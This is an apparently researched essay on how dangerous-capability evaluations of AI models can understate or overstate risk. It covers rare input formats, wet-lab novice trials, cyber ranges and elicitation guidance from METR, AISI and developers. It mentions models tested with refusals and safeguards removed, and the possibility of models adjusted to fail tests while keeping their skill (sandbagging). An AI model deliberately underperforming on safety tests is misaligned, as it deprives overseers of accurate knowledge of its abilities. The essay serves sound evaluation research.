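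| Text questions about failed experiments | 44% in biology, 38% in chemistry | Mid-2024 |
| Questions with laboratory images | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Second quarter of 2025, on two of the three |

By the end of 2025, the best models scored roughly 61% on the open-ended biology questions, compared with roughly 38% for the experts. If the feared misuse is a person asking a chatbot for written advice, both the test and the real conversation are in ordinary prose, so the third link in the claim does not hold for that kind of misuse.

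### Laboratory images

Image questions are a better candidate for a format in which models' skill is underestimated. Models passed the experts on these about a year later than on text questions about similar problems, although the experts scored no lower with images. Photographs of failed experiments paired with expert advice are probably rare on the internet.

However, reading a picture is also a skill. When Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions that are easy for people, most of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. The year-long delay could reflect poor perception, a shortage of examples, or both. The institute's image and text questions also differ in content, so the delay doesn't measure the effect of format alone.

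Some developers leave out the image questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a language model's results on only 107 of the VCT's 279 questions, because the other 172 require images. It warns against applying these results to the full test. Experts scored 21.1% on the text questions, close to the 22.2% that Zhang and colleagues give for experts on the VCT, so the image questions are apparently no harder for experts. They might still be much harder for a model, and a text-only score wouldn't show this.

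### DNA sequences

The institute also tests whether models can design plasmids, circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering. The model can use web search and biological software, and must produce a text file containing the sequence. In the easy version, the instructions include the database keys for the pieces, and the best models retrieved the pieces correctly every time. In the hard version, the model has to work out which pieces it needs. Models were improving at this, but still struggled to design a whole plasmid, for example because they joined the pieces in the wrong order.

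The perfect score on the easy version suggests the notation wasn't the main obstacle. A database query can fetch thousands of letters of DNA without the model reading them. Putting the pieces in order takes some knowledge of biology, so those failures look more like a missing skill. But a model could also know the right order and lose track of it while handling long strings of letters. An evaluator could check by asking the model to list the pieces by name before assembling them. If the list were correct and the file wrong, a program that joined the pieces would fix the problem.

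This applies to general language models that use tools. For models trained directly on DNA, such as Evo 2, the usual way of reading out predictions can miss information.

### Industrial control equipment

According to *CritBench* (2026), existing tests of AI hacking ability concentrate on areas such as websites and Linux systems, and neglect the specialised protocols of industrial equipment. If rare formats cause underestimates of that ability anywhere, they should do so with these protocols.

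A test from April 2026 seems at first to confirm this. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports tests of Anthropic's model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The model completed The Last Ones, which represents a company's network and takes 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. It never completed Cooling Tower, which includes an industrial control system.

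But the model got stuck on the ordinary IT sections of Cooling Tower. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed at the IT steps before the control system. These failures are therefore almost no evidence of how well either model handles industrial equipment.

In May, the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The model could therefore sometimes get through the industrial part. Ten attempts at each are too few to tell whether Cooling Tower was harder.

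Evaluators can avoid the ambiguity by starting the model at each stage separately, so they can test the next stage even if the model fails the one before it. The AI Security Institute had already done this for the first three stages of another range.

*CritBench* tests industrial formats more directly. Some of its 81 tasks on digital electrical substations involve reading configuration files, and others involve controlling live virtual machines. *CritBench* reports that models understood the industry's standards but struggled to manipulate systems whose state changes as the models act. Substation configuration files are specialised, but they use a form of XML, which models know well. The models mostly had trouble keeping track of a changing system, and translating the files into a more common format wouldn't give them that skill.

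Newer models may have less trouble with unfamiliar industrial formats. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran on industrial equipment in an isolated laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios, and reached the industrial control network from a compromised outer system in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services and chose the scenarios itself, so the results don't establish how models would do against equipment in general. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that unfamiliar industrial formats hide most of what current models can do.

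The IT steps that stopped models in April are also less likely to stop newer ones. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a range with stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run with their cyber safeguards disabled, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 runs out of 12, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

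### How familiar tests can overstate the danger

Scores on tests in familiar formats can overstate the risk of real harm, because exam questions leave out steps that hazardous work requires. Someone doing that work has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and carry out a good one by hand.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a randomised trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

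The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate. Participants received goals but no instructions, and they had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

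The main outcome was completing the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five people without it (6.6%) did so. The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded. This difference just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025).

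People with AI also tended to get further before failing. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, but these results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step also counts at the earlier ones. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have modestly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

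The trial can't rule out that AI helped substantially, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Even so, the trial results contrast sharply with the scores on the VCT and other biology tests that had helped Hong and colleagues select these models. They suggest that such tests overstate what a novice can get from a model, because experts write the questions in technical language and novices don't know what to ask or which answers to distrust. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

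Some of the failures came from the models, which frequently gave participants wrong sequences and reagents in the DNA task. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but they were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Better tools might have prevented some of these errors, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer of them. They also warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, so the trial may understate what an attacker with a good scaffold could do.

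Novices don't get the full benefit of a model's ability even when the whole task is on a screen. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is a little more than a threefold rise, and the paper's claim of "4.16 times more accurate" is a ratio of odds. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI scored 25.3%, about half of what models scored alone, though in principle they could have pasted in each question and copied the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, they scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%, but a few participants had found questions from that test posted online.

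Other results are more worrying. The AI Security Institute found that non-experts who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with those who used only the internet. It also reports that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But persistent people may both ask more questions and work harder, so this doesn't prove that the extra use helped. Hong and colleagues found no clear relationship between heavier use and success at growing cells.

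An exam score can therefore understate a model's skill while overstating what a novice would achieve with it. Evaluators can't assume that the two errors cancel out. A better scaffold could correct the first, and practice, a clearer interface or automated laboratory equipment could reduce the second, but attackers may have access to only some of these.

### Restating the task in a familiar format

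A rare format offers little protection if someone can restate the hazardous task in a familiar one. The hypothetical attacker needed only a day to turn industrial logs into plain English, because every line had a fixed meaning. An evaluator who gives a model only the raw logs will underestimate its ability to do the task.

Suppose a model succeeds at a share d of tasks in the rare format and a share s in the familiar one. Suppose also that restating a task in the familiar format, and turning the answer back into a usable form, preserves the details that matter in a share t of cases. An attacker who restates every task succeeds in about t × s of cases, and will prefer restating whenever t × s is larger than d.

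With invented values of 5% for d and 60% for s, a reliable translation (t = 95%) raises the success rate to 57%. A poor one (t = 5%) lowers it to 3%, so the attacker would do better leaving the task in its original format. This assumes that a bad translation always leads to failure, and that translation is no less reliable on the tasks the model could otherwise solve.

For command notations, log files and data formats, t is close to 100%, because software can convert them exactly. Software can also handle long DNA sequences, which can't usefully be turned into English. A scaffold can let the model refer to a sequence by name while a program processes the letters.

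Putting a picture into words can be the hardest part of the task. An expert who describes a dish of cells will mention the detail that explains the problem, while a novice may not notice it. An evaluator could measure this by giving a model the same harmless questions in three forms: with the picture, with an expert's description, and with a novice's description. If the expert's description raised the score, the model must have had knowledge it couldn't apply from the picture. The score with the novice's description would show how much of that knowledge an unskilled attacker could reach. A novice's skill at description matters less as models get better at reading photographs, because the novice can upload one instead.

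Acting on the answer can be just as hard. A model can explain in words how to keep cells free of contamination, but the person still has to learn the movements. This may be why participants in the laboratory trial valued YouTube so highly.

Translation also does little when the difficulty lies in the system behind the format. Programmable logic controllers are small computers that run pumps, valves and other industrial equipment. *PLCBench* (2026) argues that a security test has to go beyond finding an open service or getting a controller to accept a command, because the controller drives a physical process. A scaffold could translate every message to and from the controller into plain English, and the model would still have to predict how the equipment would respond. If the model's score stayed low after translation, the original format probably hadn't been hiding much skill.

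## What evaluators do about elicitation in practice

An attacker's ability to easily convert tasks from an awkward format matters only if evaluators haven't already converted them. According to published procedures and test reports, evaluators routinely remove a model's refusals and fix the formatting faults they notice. They less often report comparing several formats or training the model on tasks like those in the test.

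### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines on elicitation aim to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without the evaluator having to do all of that work. The evaluator divides the tasks into a development set for experiments and a test set for the final score, then follows these steps:

1. Fine-tune the model at least enough for it to follow instructions and use tools, and give it the best scaffold available. It should reliably use the format that its tools require.
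2. Run the development tasks, read the failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them.
3. Work on the most important causes until no major type of failure remains, or until the five biggest are fixed and new types keep appearing.
4. Run the test tasks, correct the failures that are easy to fix, and let the others stand.
5. Write down why the model failed each task, and declare that any safety margin is large enough to cover what further elicitation might add.

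METR calls a failure "spurious" if a little training data, a change to the scaffold or a bug fix would remove it, and the same fix would work on almost any set of tasks. Refusals and simple formatting mistakes are spurious failures. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. A "tradeoff" failure is easy to fix on one kind of task, but the fix may not help on others, or may do harm. One example is a browsing tool that can't read certain websites, each of which would need its own code.

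How an evaluator corrects for spurious failures can decide whether a model reaches an alarm threshold. In an invented example, a model completes 10 of 40 test tasks, fails 12 for spurious reasons and fails 18 for real ones, so its raw score is 25%. METR allows the evaluator to count spurious failures as successes, which raises the score to 55%. If the evaluator instead fixes the faults and reruns those 12 tasks, and the model completes 6 of them, the score is 40%. With a threshold of 50%, only counting the spurious failures as successes would set off the alarm. That method is also more cautious, since a model that gets past a formatting fault may still fail the task for another reason.

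This procedure could miss failures caused by a rare format. METR expects an attentive person with no specialist knowledge to be able to recognise spurious failures in a model's behaviour. Such a person would notice a missing bracket in a command, but might not notice that the model had misread an industrial log. The repair may also be narrow, since a program that translates one manufacturer's logs is useless for another's. The failure then looks more like a tradeoff than a spurious one.

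METR lets evaluators either fix tradeoffs during the final test or work on them only in the development set and count any that remain as real failures. Evaluators who choose the second option can follow the guidelines exactly and still underestimate the model if the development set contains no tasks in the rare format. To prevent this, they would have to include every test-set format in the development set.

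METR described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote them. To check a result, it suggested that another team could try to beat the score, or the evaluators could later compare their forecast with what people got the model to do. Evaluators could also run the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the lock changes the final score, although METR did not think this should be required.

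### What public institutes recommend

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. It asks them to establish a baseline, run a pilot study, and report negative results as well as positive ones. It also asks them to fix egregious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI's published summary of the protocol does not mention fine-tuning or trying several formats.

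Evaluators would notice some format problems anyway. Obvious formatting errors presumably count as egregious failures, and AISI repaired such errors when it tested o1 in 2024. But a model may not look broken if it writes valid commands but misreads unfamiliar data in a plausible way. AISI acknowledges that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, so a researcher can't assume that a format that suited one model will suit the next.

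*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more specific advice on format. The network has ten members, including the UK, the US, Japan and the European Union. The paper advises evaluators to adjust formatting to suit the model and to read failed runs for formatting errors and misunderstood instructions. It also advises comparing early results with the developer's published scores, because a misconfigured chat template (the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's) can make a model perform worse than it should.

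The network distinguishes between marking answers and obtaining them. Evaluators should mark every model by the same criteria, but they may need to prompt models differently to find out what each can do. Giving every model the same prompt may be a fair test of that prompt but show little about what a model can do if the prompt doesn't suit it.

To help evaluators search for a better set-up without inflating the score, the network advises them to explore with a few items, perhaps two to five, tune the prompts and settings on 70% to 80%, and keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of items matters more. Its advice on elicitation doesn't cover fine-tuning, and it leaves scaffold design for agents to other guidance.

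This separation makes the final score less precise. On a test of 100 hazardous tasks, about 25 would be left for the final run. If the model failed all 25, its true success rate could still be as high as 11% (a one-sided 95% limit), compared with 3% if it had failed all 100. The final run may also leave out a rare format entirely. If 5 of the 100 tasks came in a rare format and the evaluator chose the final 25 at random, there would be a 23% chance of including none of the 5. Splitting each format's tasks separately would avoid this.

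### What developers promise and report

The European Commission's code of practice asks developers to match the elicitation abilities of the relevant attackers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that the code also requires developers to show that their evaluations are reproducible and have internal and external validity. External validity means that the test results hold in the real world.

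A standard based on what attackers would do covers rare formats without mentioning them. If the relevant attackers would write a translation program, developers must write one too. But someone still has to judge who those attackers are and how much work they would do. In April 2025, Google DeepMind acknowledged in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that the right amount of elicitation effort remained an open question.

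Anthropic has a compliance framework for the European code and for a similar Californian law. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the tests that it carried out before releasing them that September. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic assesses them against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons:

- **CB-1:** the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons.
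- **CB-2:** the model could replace the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones.

Refusals had lowered the scores in several of these tests, so Anthropic took some results from an earlier "helpful-only" version, without the usual harmlessness safeguards. A reader could easily miss this change, because Anthropic writes earlier in the card that all the evaluations used the final version. The people who tried to plan attacks used the helpful-only version with extended reasoning, web search and research tools. It still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes that this did not significantly affect its conclusions. Anthropic doesn't describe training the model on similar tasks or comparing formats in its account of the CB-1 tests.

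An underestimate would matter little for the CB-1 threshold, because Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as though it has passed it and applies the corresponding safeguards, while saying it is hard to be fully confident whether it has. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks where Anthropic considers scores above 0.80 notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, while experts averaged 0.221.

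The CB-2 decision depends much more on the model's apparent weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short because it produces few new ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only experts are likely to catch. Participants reported that it converged on the same design however they prompted it, which is some evidence that a better prompt wouldn't have fixed the problem.

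However, Anthropic says that some of these weaknesses may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version that participants used. Removing refusals may therefore have made the model look less capable. Anthropic could check this by giving both versions the same harmless research problems, which neither should refuse. If the ordinary version did better, the expert sessions probably understated what the model could do. The automated CB-2 tests used the final version of Mythos 5.1, so they don't have this problem.

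Small changes in how a test is run can also affect the results. After Anthropic updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support newer reasoning settings, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, and they are much smaller than the format effects in obscure programming languages.

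On a third test, which involves designing DNA fragments that evade a screening system, Mythos 5.1 met every criterion for only 1 of 10 viruses. Anthropic warns that the automatic grading may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that wouldn't work, so the score could be too low or too high. Anthropic plans to stop using the test.

Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about CB-2. Anthropic noted that the new model had not improved on several of the weaknesses the company considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. If the tests of Mythos 5.1 exaggerated those weaknesses, and Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 the same way, the error would have carried over to a second release.

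OpenAI went further in its worst-case study of gpt-oss. The table compares that study with Anthropic's CB-1 tests and the three sets of guidance. "Not mentioned" means that an organisation's published account of its elicitation leaves the method out, though its staff may still have used it.

| Source | Fine-tuning | Scaffold search | Format search | Stated margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
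| METR's guidelines | Basic training for instructions and tools, at a minimum | Yes, on development tasks | Fixes for formatting faults | Evaluators declare that their margin is sufficient |
| AISI's protocol | Not mentioned | Guidance on building scaffolds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| International Network's best practice | Not mentioned | Left to other guidance | Adjust formatting to suit the model | Not mentioned |
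| Anthropic's CB-1 tests of Mythos 5.1 | Helpful-only version; no training on similar tasks mentioned | Tools supplied; no search mentioned | Not mentioned | No figure; treats the model as over the threshold |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study | Reinforcement learning on related tasks | Limited | Not mentioned | No figure; calls its hacking scores probable lower bounds |

None of the five gives a numerical margin, such as "add 15 percentage points for elicitation that we did not try". Without one, an outsider can't tell how large a format effect would have to be to change the decision.

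### The argument over fine-tuning

Testing models without their refusals seems to have spread fairly recently. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) reviewed disclosures from leading companies in March 2025 and found that the companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards. They did not standardise their methods, and they often reported results too vaguely to inform policy.

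Around the same time, a former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should train versions of their models to be as good as possible at a dangerous task, such as designing a new bioweapon, and then test those versions. Of the companies compared, only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and public reports gave limited evidence that it was following through. OpenAI's gpt-oss study, from later in 2025, is a clear example of the method, though for an open-weight model.

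One commenter on the post, who had helped start work on dangerous capability evaluations in 2022, was surprised that such training was still not the norm. The commenter recalled warning colleagues at the time that the evaluations would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. The colleagues had agreed, and had expected to start with weaker techniques and then move on to fine-tuning.

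Others regard training on similar tasks as optional. The disagreement is partly about which models the tests are for. For an open-weight model, a test without fine-tuning leaves out something an attacker would obviously try. Most users of a closed model can't change its parameters, so fine-tuning matters mainly if the developer sells it as a service, somebody steals the parameters, or an employee misuses them.

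METR gives another reason to do some fine-tuning even on a closed model. An outside evaluator may worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the test's particular tasks while keeping most of the underlying skill. Trying to improve the model's performance makes this gaming harder.

A second commenter pointed out that scaffolds also matter, and that when a model is released, nobody has yet built its most capable version. Someone agreed in a reply, but noted that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and don't seem to test those either. Testing a version that already exists would cost much less than training a new one.

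For a rare format, a translation program can sometimes elicit more capability than fine-tuning, as the chess experiments suggest, and it also works on closed models. Calling fine-tuning "essential" is therefore probably too strong. Fine-tuning becomes much harder to replace when no program can translate the format reliably, or when the model needs practice to use the format fluently.

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have moved from saying that their models lack dangerous biology skills to relying on safeguards against misuse. They then no longer need a low score to justify release, but a low score can still justify leaving out the stronger protections of a higher threshold, as with CB-2.

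### What academic papers disclose

Academic studies also shape beliefs about what models can't do, and their readers usually know even less about the elicitation. For *Frontier Lag*, first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor used a language model to extract details from 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, coding and education. They had readable full text for 4,766 of those papers.

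About 72% of the full texts described the prompting strategy. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% stated whether the model had been given any. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, 21.2% stated whether it was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did so. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) disclosed every setting that applied to their model. That share rose from 0.6% in 2023 to 3% in 2026.

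These figures measure reporting, and a researcher may have elicited a model well without describing how. Most of the papers are also about ordinary professional work rather than hazardous tasks, so they are only indirect evidence about dangerous capability evaluations. But anyone who cites such a paper to show that a model lacks a skill can rarely check whether the researchers left out an obvious repair.

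Several small omissions can add up to a large one. Gringras and Salahshoor consider a test with nine settings, each of which retains 95% of the performance a better choice would give. If the effects are independent, the test retains 0.95⁹, or 63%, of the performance the model could reach. At 90% for each setting, it retains 39%.

They also trace a coding score from 80.8% down to 9.9% through nine successive downgrades. This is much weaker evidence than it appears, because they estimated six of the steps from other comparisons, and the three they could measure directly also involved switching to a different model. The example shows how losses could multiply, but nobody has measured an eightfold loss in a single model this way.

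### Time, cost and the choice of attacker

Evaluators have practical reasons for doing less elicitation than they might like. METR (2026) had API access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before the model's release. METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself. It called the result a preliminary assessment of the model's ability to do AI research.

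For Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, METR (2026) again used API access and information from the company. METR was uncertain but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. API access lets an evaluator change the prompt and the scaffold, but doesn't by itself allow fine-tuning. If an evaluator relies on the developer's scores, any mistakes in how the developer obtained them also affect the evaluation. But the developer usually knows better than anyone which formats its model handles well.

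A full search takes a lot of resources. Testing four formats and three scaffolds, with and without fine-tuning, gives 24 set-ups. Running each one ten times on 100 tasks would take 24,000 attempts, some of which might last for hours. The International Network says that which items evaluators with limited resources should prioritise is still an open question.

A search for large format effects can be much smaller. Suppose a model succeeds at 5% of tasks in one format and 40% in another. On 20 development tasks, the evaluator would expect one success in the first format and eight in the second. Testing four formats on these tasks would take 80 attempts, and the evaluator could then spend the remaining time on the format with the highest score. This pilot would miss a difference of five percentage points, but a gap that small matters only when the score is close to the threshold.

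Fine-tuning can also teach the model the skill the test is meant to measure. The score would then overstate what the model could do for a novice who couldn't provide the same training. METR says developers should not train models on solutions to the test tasks. Training on harmless exercises in the same format carries less of this risk, but someone has to write the exercises.

Evaluators can also match their effort to the attacker. AISI points out that an attacker's technical ability, knowledge of the subject and access to computing power may all be limited. An evaluator concerned about a lone novice can reasonably leave out a million-dollar reinforcement learning run, but can rarely leave out a translation program, because a coding agent could write one for the novice in minutes.

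Attackers also outnumber evaluators, so together they can try more strategies. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 different strategies, one of them might produce a large gain within a week. It expects evaluators to declare only that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, not to rule out that possibility. If each strategy has an independent 2% chance of producing a large gain, an evaluator who tries five has about a 10% chance of finding at least one that does, while a community that tries 100 has an 87% chance. A safety margin has to allow for that difference, even when every individual attacker is less skilled than the evaluator.
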